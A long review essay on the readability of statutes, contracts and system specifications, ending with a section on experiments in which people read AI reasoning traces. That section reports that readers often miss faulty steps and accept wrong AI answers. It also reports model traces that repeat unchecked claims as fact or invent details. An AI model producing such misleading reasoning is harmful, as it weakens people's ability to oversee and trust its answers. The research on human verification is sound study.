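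The two countries added law in different ways. In the United States, cross-references multiplied at the same rate as words, while sections and other subdivisions multiplied faster. The average subdivision therefore became shorter, which may make it easier to read by itself, but readers have more subdivisions to put together. In Germany, cross-references grew fastest, so a page of German law now contains more of them than it did in 1994. Katz and colleagues argue that both patterns make the law harder to navigate, because people have to collect information from more places to understand one rule. Most legal databases add to this difficulty because they seldom let readers view chosen provisions side by side.

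That argument is plausible, but it is inferred from the structure of the text. Katz and colleagues didn't test how easily readers could find answers in the Code of 1994 compared with the Code of 2018. Cross-references can also save readers work. If ten sections refer to one definition, a reader has to learn it only once, whereas ten separate definitions might differ in small ways.

*A Century of Evolution* (Jeong, Holehouse and colleagues, 2025) extended the record back to 1926. Early editions of the Code exist only as scanned pages full of recognition errors, such as "Sienators". The researchers corrected these errors with an AI model and checked samples by hand. The 1926 edition still had so many errors that they left it out of their statistical checks.

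They found that vocabulary grows much more slowly than text. In most of the Code's titles, which are its main divisions by subject, the number of different words rises roughly with the square root of the total number of words, so a title that quadruples in length only about doubles its vocabulary. Vocabulary grew most slowly in customs law, where quadrupling the text would add only about 40% more different words. The Code has therefore grown largely by reusing words it already contained. A glossary would help a newcomer with rare words, but it wouldn't show how new provisions affect old ones.

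Jeong and colleagues also mapped the references between titles. The title on commerce and trade, for example, often refers to the titles on taxation and agriculture, so a specialist in one area may have to read law from another. The Code also leaves out the regulations that government agencies issue under the statutes. *Measuring Law Over Time* (2021) includes them and finds that they increasingly dominate US federal law.

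Contracts between companies have grown even faster. In *Why Have M&A Contracts Grown?*, John Coates (2016) studied two decades of merger and acquisition agreements and found that their typical length had increased from 35 to 88 single-spaced pages. At least about a fifth of the growth came from substantive new terms, many of them responses to new legal risks and to changes in how buyers financed their deals. On a readability formula, the older agreements scored as suitable for someone with 20 years of schooling and the newer ones for someone with 30. Such formulas mostly reflect the length of words and sentences, so the scores are best taken as a sign that the sentences got longer.

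Jennejohn, Nyarko and Talley (2022) explain in *Contractual Evolution* that terms like these change as new laws, court decisions and economic shocks give lawyers reasons to revise them, and as lawyers carry what they learn in one deal into the next. On this account, merger agreements grow partly because they accumulate lawyers' experience. A later reader can rarely tell from the text which experience led to a clause, or whether the danger it addressed has passed.

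### The pari passu clause

Governments borrow from investors by issuing bonds. For decades many of these bonds contained a short promise that they would rank *pari passu*, Latin for "in equal step", with the country's other unsecured foreign debts. There are two ways to read it:

- The country must not give its other debts a higher legal rank than these bonds.
- Whenever the country pays its other lenders, it must pay these bondholders in proportion.

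The difference matters little until a country defaults. Most bondholders then usually accept new bonds worth less than the old ones, while a few refuse and demand the full amount. Under the first reading, the country can pay those who accepted and leave the others to sue. Under the second, the few who refused can stop everyone else from being paid.

In 2000 a court in Brussels accepted the second reading in a case brought by Elliott Associates, an investment fund that had bought defaulted Peruvian debt at a discount and wanted full payment. The court order threatened to interrupt Peru's payments to its other creditors, and Peru settled.

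After that decision, lawyers made almost no attempt to clarify the clause in the great majority of new sovereign debt contracts, though they could have added a sentence saying which reading the parties intended. Mitu Gulati and Robert Scott report this in *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction* (2013), for which they examined more than a thousand such contracts and interviewed the people who worked on them. The lawyers also could not agree on what the clause was for. Equal rank is useful when a company goes bankrupt, because a court then shares out the assets according to rank, but no court does this for a country.

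Gulati and Scott blame the economics of large law firms. These firms earn their fees from many similar deals, so copying the last contract is quick and cheap, and no single client has much reason to pay for research that would benefit the whole market. Altering the clause was also risky, because a country that clarified the wording in its new bonds might seem to admit that the old wording had the meaning it feared.

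The question came before a federal court in New York in a case about Argentina's bonds. In 2012 the court barred Argentina from paying the holders of its restructured bonds unless it also paid the investors suing it in full, about $1.3 billion. The appeals court upheld the decision, but relied partly on Argentina's conduct, which included passing a law against settling with investors who had refused to exchange their old bonds. Argentina missed a payment on the restructured bonds in 2014 and settled with the main holdouts in 2016.

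The clause was difficult for a different reason from the severance sentence. It was short, and lawyers could easily translate the Latin, but even specialists couldn't predict what it would do after a default. A plain-English version that promised the bonds would "rank equally" would not have settled the question. In 2014 an association of bond-market firms published a standard clause that expressly denies any duty to make equal or proportionate payments. This clause is longer than most of the old ones but far easier to audit.

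### In defence of long contracts

As the revised clause shows, one good argument for length is that added text can settle a question that has already cost somebody a great deal of money. At least some of the growth in merger agreements comes from additions like this. Half a page on financing may seem excessive to a reader who doesn't know what happened to a buyer whose lenders withdrew. Deleting it would make the contract easier to read, but it would also make it harder to predict what happens if lenders withdraw.

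Lawyers also defend familiar wording, even when it is ugly, because courts have already interpreted it. The University of Texas article warns that replacing a legal term with an everyday word can introduce risk or require a longer explanation of what the term meant. But it adds that there are fewer such terms than some drafters claim. It cites a 1985 analysis of a standard real estate purchase agreement, which found that courts had interpreted or defined only 3% of the words. Those words may be among the most important in the agreement, so the figure doesn't make them safe to change, but it suggests that an editor could leave them alone and still revise most of the text. Old, familiar wording can also lack a settled meaning, as the pari passu clause did.

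The article's other argument is that few people need to read a commercial contract from end to end. The contracts that Martínez and colleagues collected were agreements between businesses with lawyers on each side, not apartment leases or credit-card terms. The lawyers can explain the contracts to their clients, and rewriting them would cost money. The article quotes estimates that at most 9% of contracts lead to a dispute and fewer than one in a thousand to a lawsuit.

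Consumers don't read long contracts. In *What do consumers understand about predispute arbitration agreements?*, people shown a 28-page bank contract on a web page stayed there for an average of 37 seconds, excluding outliers, which is long enough to read about 190 words. The clause that sent disputes to private arbitration was more than 1,500 words long. Better sentences would be of little use to people who left the page before reaching them, although some might stay longer if the contract were two pages.

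Low rates of dispute are reasonable evidence that most unread contracts do no harm. They are weaker evidence that anyone understands the contracts, since people don't dispute overcharges they never notice. The argument also depends on having a specialist who can explain the text when a problem arises. In sovereign debt, those specialists were the people Gulati and Scott interviewed.

### Sentences and linked rules

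The severance clause can show what rewriting leaves behind. Even with its definition in a separate sentence, a reader can't tell whether the Company will cut the Executive's pay without knowing when a payment attracts excise tax. The answer is in Title 26 of the US Code. Section 4999 imposes the tax and refers to section 280G for the conditions. In outline, and leaving out several exceptions:

- The rules cover payments that an executive receives because the company has changed hands.
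- The base amount is the executive's average annual pay over the previous five years.
- The tax applies if the payments come to at least three times the base amount.
- If it applies, the executive owes 20% of everything above one times the base amount.

Each rule is one plain sentence. Now suppose the base amount is $300,000 and the payments come to $1,000,000. The threshold is $900,000, so the tax applies, and it is 20% of $700,000:

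| Cut in severance pay | Payments | Excise tax | Left after excise tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000,000 | $140,000 | $860,000 |
| $50,000 | $950,000 | $130,000 | $820,000 |
| $101,000 | $899,000 | $0 | $899,000 |

Such clauses exist because a large enough cut leaves the Executive better off. A cut of $50,000 leaves the Executive worse off than no cut at all, but it would still comply with the clause, which states only that the Company "shall reduce the severance pay". The shortened clause and the plain version both have this serious fault. To find it, a reader has to combine the contract with four rules from another document and do the arithmetic.

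The legal experiments measured how much readers gain when an editor simplifies the sentences without changing the rules. Laypeople's recall rose by roughly 7 to 12 percentage points, a moderate gain. None of the experiments varied the number of rules a reader had to combine. A researcher could vary both by writing the severance clause with and without center-embedding, attaching one rule to some copies of each version and four to others, and asking people how much the Executive will receive. If plain sentences helped as much with four rules as with one, but most people still got the four-rule version wrong, the remaining difficulty would come from the rules.

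Some links are easier to remove than others. If a contract defines "Total Payments" 60 pages before using it, an editor can repeat the definition where the reader needs it, although someone then has to keep the two copies the same. But an editor can't remove the tax threshold, because it determines who owes the money, and only Congress can replace it with something simpler.

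## Specification languages: case reports and practitioner surveys

A contract has to be written in sentences, but engineers who specify a system can also use formulas, diagrams or tables. Some teams tried several of these on one system and reported which ones their reviewers could follow. Their documents ran to hundreds of pages, far longer than any text in the experiments on queries and contracts, and their reviewers had practical reasons to find mistakes. However, the designers of the winning format usually wrote the report, and no second team used a rival format for comparison.

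### An aircraft collision-avoidance system

TCAS II is a device in airliners that tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilot to climb or descend if one comes too close. Its 1983 standard combined English with about 300 pages of pseudocode, program-like text for human readers. All the variables were global, as in early COBOL, and people had been patching the text for years. Because the standard mixed what the device must do with how its software did it, a committee from industry and government began in 1990 to write a separate requirements specification in fairly ordinary English.

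Leveson, Heimdahl and their colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, were writing an experimental formal specification of the same system. The committee then adopted it as the official one and abandoned the English version. *Requirements Specification for Process-Control Systems* (Leveson, Heimdahl and colleagues, 1992) doesn't explain why, so the decision is weak evidence that the English was unreadable. It gives much more detail about what went wrong with the team's own drafts.

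The team described TCAS II as a set of states, with a condition for each move from one state to another. They first wrote the conditions in predicate calculus, the notation of mathematical logic, which felt natural to them. Their reviewers included pilots, airline representatives, manufacturers and officials of the US aviation regulator, and most were not computer scientists. The reviewers found the formulas unreadable and told the team to use something else. The team then admitted that they too had trouble reading the longer formulas.

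Next they replaced the logical phrases with English phrases and added a list matching the two. This version looked more readable but gave no appreciable advantage, because the logic was as complicated as before. It is one of the few cases in which a team changed mainly the wording, and the result suggests that unfamiliar symbols were not the main obstacle. The reviewers accepted the third attempt, a layout called an AND/OR table.

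### One condition in three forms

TCAS II sorts other aircraft into four classes, from "threat" down to "other traffic". One condition determines when a threat drops straight to the lowest class. In a single English sentence it might read:

> A threat becomes other traffic if it has stopped reporting its altitude and its bearing or its range is invalid or it is neither proximate traffic nor a potential threat or it is on the ground.

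As a formula, where ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not", it is:

```
(altitude lost ∧ (¬bearing valid ∨ ¬range valid
                  ∨ (¬proximate ∧ ¬potential threat)))
∨ on ground
```

The AND/OR table, with its row labels put into plainer words, is:

| The other aircraft | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| has stopped reporting its altitude | T | T | T | · |
| has a valid bearing | F | · | T | · |
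| has a valid range | · | F | T | · |
| counts as proximate traffic | · | · | F | · |
| counts as a potential threat | · | · | F | · |
| is on the ground | · | · | · | T |

Each column is one way for the condition to be true. Every T and F in the column must match the facts, and a dot means the row doesn't matter.

Suppose an aircraft in flight is still reporting its altitude but has lost its valid bearing. The table quickly shows that the aircraft isn't downgraded to "other traffic", because columns 1 to 3 fail on the first row and column 4 fails on the last. A reader who matches the brackets correctly gets the same answer from the formula. The English sentence doesn't show how far "and" extends, so a reader who takes each "or" as the start of a new alternative would conclude that the aircraft is downgraded.

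After a ten-minute tutorial on the notation, the reviewers quickly found errors in the team's first version of the system. The dots also helped, because experts who had to consider whether a row really didn't matter noticed things the team had left out. This is good evidence that people from outside computing could audit the tables, but weaker evidence that tables were better than every alternative. The team found some errors itself while developing the notation, and rewriting a long text in any format gives the writer a second look at it.

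### What the tables did not solve

A table needs a separate column for every combination of alternatives. If a condition has five parts and each part can be true in two ways, the formula needs five short bracketed expressions, but the table needs 2⁵ = 32 columns. Some of the TCAS II tables became very complicated, and the same logic kept recurring, so the team moved parts of it into separate named tables called macros.

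"Potential threat" in the table above is one of these macros. To be a potential threat, an aircraft must pass a range test. If it isn't reporting its altitude, the TCAS II aircraft must also be flying below 15,500 feet. For example, an intruder in flight might pass the range test, have a valid bearing and range, and not count as proximate traffic, but have stopped reporting its altitude. If the TCAS II aircraft is at 12,000 feet, the intruder is a potential threat and column 3 fails. If the TCAS II aircraft is at 16,000 feet, column 3 succeeds and the intruder drops to other traffic. The table above doesn't include the TCAS II aircraft's altitude, so a reader who consults only that table can't tell that it matters.

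Leveson and colleagues made such links easier to follow by giving each name a subscript with its type and page number. The subscript m-314, for example, refers to a macro on page 314. They printed the main diagrams on fold-out pages that stayed visible from anywhere in the document, and the index had more than 500 entries. They printed both the number and the label for constants so that readers wouldn't have to keep turning to an appendix.

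They also stopped following a common piece of advice about managing complexity. Their early models hid as much detail as possible at each level, so that readers had only a little to take in at a time. But conditions often referred to states on a hidden level, which made those conditions very hard to understand. The final specification had only two levels in most places.

Some of the complexity was in the system itself, so a clearer format could show it to readers but couldn't remove it. For over 15 years, people had changed the pseudocode in whatever way was quickest, and the reasons survived only in old memos and people's memories. The Irvine team first built a simpler model, then had to complicate it to match errors and poor decisions in devices already flying.

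### What became of the specification

In 1992 the team hoped that future versions of TCAS II would return to a simpler design. In *Designing a Requirements Specification Language*, Leveson (1998) recalled that the team had been "only half-satisfied" with its language, although the officials liked it.

*Using julia as a Specification Language* (Moss, 2015) shows that the 2008 edition of the standard still contained the pseudocode, in two styles, one close to English and one built from short variable names. The edition also included state charts, the kind of diagram from which the Irvine language had developed, because people had perceived gaps in the pseudocode. *ACAS X* (Rosenkrans, 2014) quotes Michael Castle, an engineer working for the regulator, as saying that only "a small set of people really understand the pseudocode" and that improvements depended on them. Castle was presenting the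 system's replacement, so he had a reason to stress the old one's faults. Still, the engineers continued to depend on pseudocode that few of them could read, even though outside experts could read the official specification.

The replacement, ACAS X, depends much less on written rules for choosing a manoeuvre. Its designers compute in advance a table of penalties for each possible action in each situation, and the device chooses the action with the lowest penalty. In one of Castle's examples, giving no alert has a penalty of 0.8 and levelling off has a penalty of 0.1, so the device tells the pilot to level off. Nobody could audit the table by reading the numbers, so engineers simulate many encounters and examine how the system behaves.

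The surrounding logic still has to be written out, and the engineers do this by pairing English with code in the programming language Julia. One passage sets out when to mark a nearby aircraft as proximate. The English says the tracking data must be "of sufficient quality", and the code defines this exactly: either the other aircraft reports its altitude or its bearing is valid. The English also explains that the code doesn't check for a valid range because an earlier part of the system has already removed aircraft without one. A reader of the code alone might take the missing check for a fault. Engineers can also run the code to test it, which they couldn't do with the old pseudocode.

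### Why prose failed on the A-7

The A-7 was a US Navy attack aircraft, and its flight program calculated the aircraft's position and when to release weapons. In the late 1970s a Navy team that included the software engineer David Parnas wanted to rebuild the program, but first had to establish what the existing one was supposed to do. No document was entirely accurate, and nobody could answer all the team's questions. Unlike Leveson and colleagues writing about the TCAS II committee, Heninger (1980) explains in *Specifying Software Requirements for Complex Systems* why the team gave up on prose. An early draft described the program's functions in prose, which made specific answers hard to find and hid gaps and inconsistencies.

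The team invented tables in which a gap would be visible. This one, slightly simplified, gives the magnetic heading that the program sends to a display:

| Navigation mode | Send the heading from the sensors | Send 0 (north) |
|---|---|---|
| Any of five normal modes | Always | Never |
| Inertial platform has failed | Platform switch is not off | Platform switch is off |

The conditions in each row must cover every case and must not overlap. The second row passes, because the switch is either off or not off. If the first condition had been "switch is at NORM", a reader applying this rule would have seen that several other switch positions were missing. A prose sentence such as "the heading is 0 if the platform has failed and the switch is off" does not prompt the reader to look for missing cases.

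Heninger remarks that a reviewer can recognize an error much more easily than an omission. The team applied this idea to future changes. Besides listing possible changes, they listed assumptions they expected always to hold, and the engineers who maintained the program rejected all but four. People who might never have thought to suggest a change could easily object to a statement that ruled it out.

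The finished document condensed several shelves of documentation into 500 pages, and developing and applying the methods took about 17 person-months. It was meant for experienced programmers who already had a general idea of what the program was for, and for looking up answers, not learning about the system. Heninger reports the maintainers' plans to use it for training and testing, but not how well it later served them. Software that checked the tables in an updated version later found a significant number of errors that human readers had missed despite the careful layout.

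### A test on twelve students

*Investigating the Readability of State-Based Formal Requirements Specification Languages* (Zimmerman, Lundqvist and Leveson, 2002) compared formats directly. Twelve graduate students, half in computer science and half in aeronautics, read several versions of the same specifications. In one part, they read the rules for choosing an airliner's speed mode during a climb as English, a logical formula, a diagram of logic gates and AND/OR tables. The questions involved finding a passage, interpreting the notation, predicting what the system would do, and changing the rules.

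Nine of the 12 students ranked the tables most readable. English came second overall, then the diagram, and seven students put the formula last. The English version may have done fairly well because it was a numbered list with indented alternatives, which is much clearer than the run-on sentence about threats above. The list gives the conditions for economy mode in three numbered items, while the table uses eight columns for the same combinations.

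Accuracy was generally high in every format, so the main evidence for tables is that the students preferred them. Students had the clearest difficulty when editing the formula, where four made mistakes, mostly with brackets. The researchers didn't time individual answers, and each format had its own questions, which may have differed in difficulty. Their own group had also invented the AND/OR tables, although they stressed that they weren't trying to prove the tables better. They described the study as preliminary.

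Other parts of the test give good reason to distrust preferences. The table below covers two of the tested features. Internal events are signals that one part of a specification sends to another to control the order of steps.

| Feature | What the students thought | How they did |
|---|---|---|
| States grouped inside larger states | All 12 found this easier to read than a flat version | Half made reading errors that they didn't make with the flat version |
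| Internal events | Seven found the version with events more readable | Eleven couldn't edit it correctly |

Students' opinions of macros also depended on the task. Eleven thought the version with macros was easier to edit, but when students could choose which version to use for answering questions, 11 chose the one without macros. They complained about turning pages to find out what a name stood for.

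The speed-mode specification, as printed, contains a conflict that is hard to see in any of the formats. The mode shall be "Default" when the engine-out setting becomes engaged, and "Economy" when the flight computer has a request for economy during a climb. If the setting becomes engaged during such a climb, both rules apply, and neither has priority. Each mode has its own table, so a person who reads the tables one at a time will find nothing wrong. None of the 18 questions covered a case like this, so the test showed more about reading one condition than about checking a set of conditions for conflicts.

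### Mathematical notations

Z is a specification language based on set theory and logic. In a notation of this kind, the rule about reordering stock might be:

```
∀ i : Item • stock(i) ≤ order_point(i) ⇒ i ∈ reorder_list
```

This means that for every item, if its stock is at or below its order point, it is on the reorder list. But ⇒ works in only one direction, so a system that also listed items with plenty of stock would satisfy the rule. To exclude that, the writer needs ⇔, "if and only if". A reader could easily miss the difference between these similar arrows, much as readers of SQL misjudge AND.

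Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014) studied the readability of Z and reported that reading and working with formal specifications was still "a real challenge". They recommended ways of writing Z that would make the mathematics easier to relate to requirements in ordinary language. Zimmerman and colleagues describe earlier experiments on dividing up a Z specification, which suggested that a few named parts could help readers but several nested parts might not. They add that engineers can need three to six months of training to use some formal languages effectively, whereas the TCAS II reviewers had needed ten minutes for the tables.

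The trouble with long specifications therefore can't fairly be blamed on English, since the TCAS II reviewers rejected symbols as firmly as the A-7 team rejected prose. In both projects the format that worked was a table, which made reading easier by separating the alternatives.

In a pilot for a larger study, Carew, Exton and colleagues devised a direct comparison of an English specification with a formal one. Both gave the rules for counting votes in Irish elections, one as the legal text and the other as a Java program. Irish counts transfer votes between candidates over several rounds, so the rules are a much better test of following a long procedure than a single condition would be.

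### Languages that kept English

Some designers kept English sentences and restricted what writers could do with them. Attempto Controlled English, from the University of Zurich, is a well-known example. A program translates each sentence into logic by fixed rules. Consider this sentence:

> A customer inserts a card that is valid and opens an account.

In the sentence "A customer inserts a card that is valid and opens an account", ordinary English allows either the customer or the card to open the account, though the customer is the more likely reading. Attempto always takes it to be the customer, and a writer who means the card must write "that is valid and that opens an account". This rule removes the ambiguity for the program, but a reader who doesn't know it must still guess. Kuhn's survey rates Attempto's single sentences as natural, but not its whole documents.

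Apple released AppleScript in 1993 so that ordinary users could automate their computers. A script looks like this:

```
tell application "Finder"
    delete every file of folder "Reports" whose name contains "draft"
end tell
```

Anyone can tell what the script does, but it stops working if a user changes the end of the second line to `with "draft" in the name`, which is equally good English. William Cook, one of AppleScript's developers, wrote in a 2007 retrospective that the experiment with natural-looking syntax had not succeeded. He thought AppleScript was easy to read but hard to write, and that its many ways of phrasing the same command confused programmers more than they helped. This is an insider's opinion rather than a measurement, and a readable three-line script shows only local legibility. Cook's conclusion agrees with Moyne's complaint about English-like query languages.

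Gherkin is probably the closest modern counterpart to COBOL's promise to managers. It belongs to behaviour-driven development, a method that, according to ACCU's *Effective Behavior Driven Development*, began in the mid-2000s as a way to make technical practices more accessible and bring them closer to business needs. In Gherkin, a team specifies software through examples:

```
Scenario: Stock falls to the order point
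    Given the order point for desks is 50
    And there are 52 desks in stock
    When a customer buys 2 desks
    Then the system orders more desks
```

Programmers attach code to each line so that a computer can run the example as a test. Binamungu, Embury and Konstantinou explain in *Maintaining Behaviour Driven Development Specifications* that the same text is then both a specification for business staff and a check on the program.

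In one annual survey of agile software teams, 19% of respondents reported using the method. But, as with COBOL, use by programmers doesn't show that business staff read the text. Binamungu, Embury and Konstantinou, in *Characterising the Quality of Behaviour Driven Development Specifications*, say only that non-technical people can read such specifications "in theory". Alshammari (2025), in *On the Use of User Interface Specific Domain Gherkin*, describes the language as easy for everyone involved to understand, but reports that earlier research found stakeholders struggling to express themselves with it. Both can be true if reading a scenario is much easier than writing one, as Cook thought was the case with AppleScript.

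A larger problem for an auditor is that a collection of scenarios can run to hundreds of examples. The one above is clear, but it doesn't state the rule. Another might start with 51 desks, with three sold, which tests nearly the same thing. A third might start with 60, with five sold and no order expected. From these a reader can guess that the system reorders at 50 or below. But to find out whether it orders again while a delivery is on its way, the reader would have to search the whole collection for an example, and there may not be one.

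Duplicates also make changes harder. If the company decides to reorder only when stock falls below 50, the team has to find and correct every scenario that ends at exactly 50. Gherkin has an advantage over a contract or a prose specification here, because the computer runs the examples. Once the programmers change the software, any scenario that still expects an order at 50 should fail, showing the team which ones to correct. This works only if the code behind each line does what the English describes. If the code for "the system orders more desks" checks only that an order exists, the test will also pass when the system has ordered chairs, and a manager couldn't tell that from reading the scenario.

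## Experiments with people reading AI reasoning traces

COBOL's designers intended managers to read it, but companies train reasoning models mainly to reach right answers, and few put much effort into making the traces easy to follow.

Almost anyone can understand the sentences in the triangle trace, with its invented law of Newton's. It is harder to identify which sentences led to the final answer of 5, since the last ones point to 2.92. To catch the error, a reader has to know something about triangles or about Newton. Researchers have tested all three abilities since 2025, and people are much better at some than at others.

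### Useful for training, tiring to read

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared what helps a model with what suits a reader. They trained four small models, two from the Llama family and two from the Qwen family, on questions about which facts in a person's life held at the same time. Each training example included one of four kinds of text:

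- a raw trace from DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that shows its full reasoning
- a summary of that trace by another model
- an explanation of the answer, which the other model wrote afterwards
- a trace that an ordinary program assembled from the relevant facts, so that every step was correct

The raw traces produced the most accurate model in three cases out of four, while the program's traces were among the least useful. The researchers then recruited 100 people, 25 for each kind of text. Each person read five examples and gave ratings from 1 to 5:

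| Rating | Raw R1 traces | Summaries | Explanations | Program's traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I could follow each step" | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Consistent with the given facts | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

The traces that were best for training were the hardest for people to read. Even so, the rating of 3.46 is above the middle of the scale, so readers leaned towards agreeing that they could follow each step of the raw traces, though they found the work exhausting.

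The figures for mental demand need some caution. The raw traces scored far above all three alternatives, but Bhambri and colleagues report a statistically significant difference only from the program's traces, which is odd for such large gaps. All the scores are also opinions, and nobody was tested on what they had understood. The students who compared specification formats in 2002 sometimes preferred the version in which they made more mistakes.

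### Traces that double back

For *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026), nine experienced users of reasoning models answered an online survey about a trace that contained errors. They had to understand the trace, find the faulty steps and explain what caused them. Several complained that the trace was too long and had no summary. One said that the model usually forgot the method it had used earlier. Four couldn't connect conclusions to premises because the reasoning branched, jumped or went back to revise earlier steps.

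Nine people are too few to tell how common these problems are, but it is easy to see how self-correction causes them. When a model writes "wait, that's wrong", the mistaken sentences stay in the text, and the reader has to remember which claims still hold. Readers of the invoice program had to do something similar with the shared RATE.

Two traces in the same paper show how this works over a longer text. In a 97-step arithmetic trace, the model writes that it must borrow one from the thousands but never reduces the thousands digit. It then reaches impossible results, such as a digit equal to 10, and goes back several times to adjust other digits. In the second trace, about a baseball player's 1977 record, the model first gives some statistics from memory and marks them as uncertain. Later it repeats them as facts without having checked them, so a reader who starts there has no reason to doubt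 them.

The researchers built a tool to find such faults. It splits a trace into sentences, checks factual claims against web searches, and translates the logical steps into formulas that a solver can test. On 13 traces with about 2,000 sentences in total, it found 80% of the faulty sentences, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were faulty. GPT-5 with a simple published prompt found 66% of the faulty sentences, and 43% of its flags were correct. Many of the tool's false alarms came in bursts, because one wrongly flagged step cast doubt on every later step that relied on it.

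Sixteen people then tried the tool, which also draws the trace as a diagram, and rated it 6.25 out of 7 on average for locating errors. No comparison group read the plain text, so the ratings don't show how much the tool helped. One participant said that finding the root cause still took "a fair amount of reasoning".

### Which steps mattered

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can identify which earlier sentence a later one depended on. They deleted one sentence at a time from traces that DeepSeek R1 and Qwen-3 wrote for easy school problems. If the model then wrote a different sentence at a chosen later point, they counted the original sentence there as dependent on the deleted one.

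In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the question is how far he runs in total. The later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." Readers had to choose among four earlier ones, here partly paraphrased:

- A. James is doing sprints.
- B. He runs three sprints three times a week, and each is 60 metres.
- C. "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- D. "First, let's understand the components here."

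The right answer is C. Without it, the model starts a different sentence: "So first, maybe I should find..." B is the natural choice because it contains the figure, but the model doesn't need B, presumably because the question also gives the length of a sprint.

Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 such questions, with a hint showing how the later sentence would begin if the crucial one were missing. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best reader scored 48%. Neither a scientific background nor taking longer made a difference. On half the questions, at least 50% of the readers chose the same answer, but that answer was right only 40% of the time. Readers scored 20.9% on traces by Qwen-3, which is worse than guessing, and 37.8% on traces by R1.

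Levy and colleagues measured whether the next sentence changed, not whether the final answer did. James's weekly total is 540 metres with or without a remark about breaking the problem down. Someone checking that total needs the premises that support it, and B is a good answer to which premises those are. The test is more relevant to someone who wants to know why a model did something, such as why an agent deleted a file. That person would probably look for the sentence that gives the best reason, and the readers in this study were usually wrong when they tried something similar.

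### Catching an error

People are good at catching wrong answers to easy questions. In *ReTrace* (2025), readers of raw traces correctly judged whether the answer was right in 17 of 18 cases, but the questions were simple enough to check without much help from the trace. Some readers became more doubtful after seeing the model check itself repeatedly.

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 125 university students to find planted errors in solutions of four to seven steps. One problem is to find the area, in square feet, of a bathroom floor with ten six-inch tiles along its width and 20 along its length. A faulty solution might correctly multiply 60 by 120 to get 7,200 but never convert inches to feet. The correct area is 50 square feet.

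Students who read plain text judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly and located 66.1% of the faulty steps. An interactive diagram raised both figures to about 85%. Nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong, so answering "wrong" every time would have scored 90%, more than any group's average. The share of faulty steps located is therefore the better measure. Students with plain text missed about a third of the faults, even though the texts were only a few lines of school mathematics and the students had been told to look for errors.

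The kind of error also matters. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people a picture of a social situation, a model's moral verdict on it, and the reasoning behind the verdict. Some of the reasoning was sound, and some had one planted error:

| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% |
| A necessary step is missing | 39.4% |
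| One step contradicts another | 69.0% |
| An invented detail | 66.3% |

Readers noticed most contradictions and inventions but fewer than half of the omissions. Some may have thought the missing step too obvious to need stating. But Heninger also wrote that reviewers of the A-7 specification missed omissions. Omissions were also the most common fault in the model reasoning that Park and colleagues examined, which had no planted errors.

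Six AI models had similar trouble, catching between 30% and 68% of the omissions. When the researchers asked specifically about missing premises, detection rose to 90%, but the model also reported errors in half of the sound chains. A person using it as an assistant would have to check many false alarms.

### Whether a trace makes people trust wrong answers

In the experiment on moral verdicts, people who missed an error in the model's reasoning trusted the model about as much as people who had read sound reasoning. This doesn't show that the reasoning created their trust, because every participant saw some reasoning. Testing that requires a comparison with people who see only the answer.

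In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) did so with hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited high-school graduates who knew some mathematics and science but mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves. The five groups had 25 people each, and each person judged eight answers by DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong.

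| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

People who read a full trace accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones than people who saw only the answer, so they were slightly better judges. This result doesn't support the conclusion in the paper's abstract that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. The argument in favour increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers, and only the arguments for and against clearly reduced acceptance of wrong ones. Each figure is based on about 100 judgements, though, so differences of a few points could easily be chance.

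The traces were still a weak safeguard, because readers accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Their sense of having understood a trace was also a poor guide. When readers found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and were right 56% of the time. When they didn't, they accepted 36% and were right 67% of the time.

Many users never see a full trace. According to a survey in *When the Chain Breaks*, the chat products of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI showed only summaries in March 2026, while those of DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed the raw text. Summaries are much less tiring to read, but they may omit the step that went wrong.

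A larger experiment did find that reasoning made people defer too much. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) had 752 people decide which job candidates to hire, with advice from an AI model. For the last 20 candidates, participants had a personality rating for each candidate, which counted more than anything else. The researchers told them that the model didn't have this rating. Participants who saw only the model's advice agreed with it in 77.3% of cases, and those who also saw its reasoning agreed in more than 81%. The personality ratings improved decisions by 18 percentage points among people who saw only the advice, but by 15 or 16 points among those who also saw the reasoning.

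The original reasoning was "excessively long", so the researchers had a model condense it into one or three reasons for the decision, leaving out any doubts. These participants therefore didn't read raw traces either. The condensed version was much like the one-sided argument in the exam experiment, which led people to accept wrong answers most often. Together, the two studies suggest that a tidy argument for an answer misleads readers more than a messy record of the work does, but no large experiment has compared the two directly.

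### Longer texts and the work of agents

Very few experiments have varied the length of the reasoning. In the hiring study, three paragraphs had the same effect as one. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 24 professionals a model's answers to 15 questions from a test of critical thinking. Each answer included an analysis and was between 42 and 150 words long in total. In seven of the answers, the researchers had reversed the conclusion but left the analysis intact. They estimated that people had a 25% chance of judging a wrong answer correctly if the text was short, 54% if it was medium and 31% if it was long.

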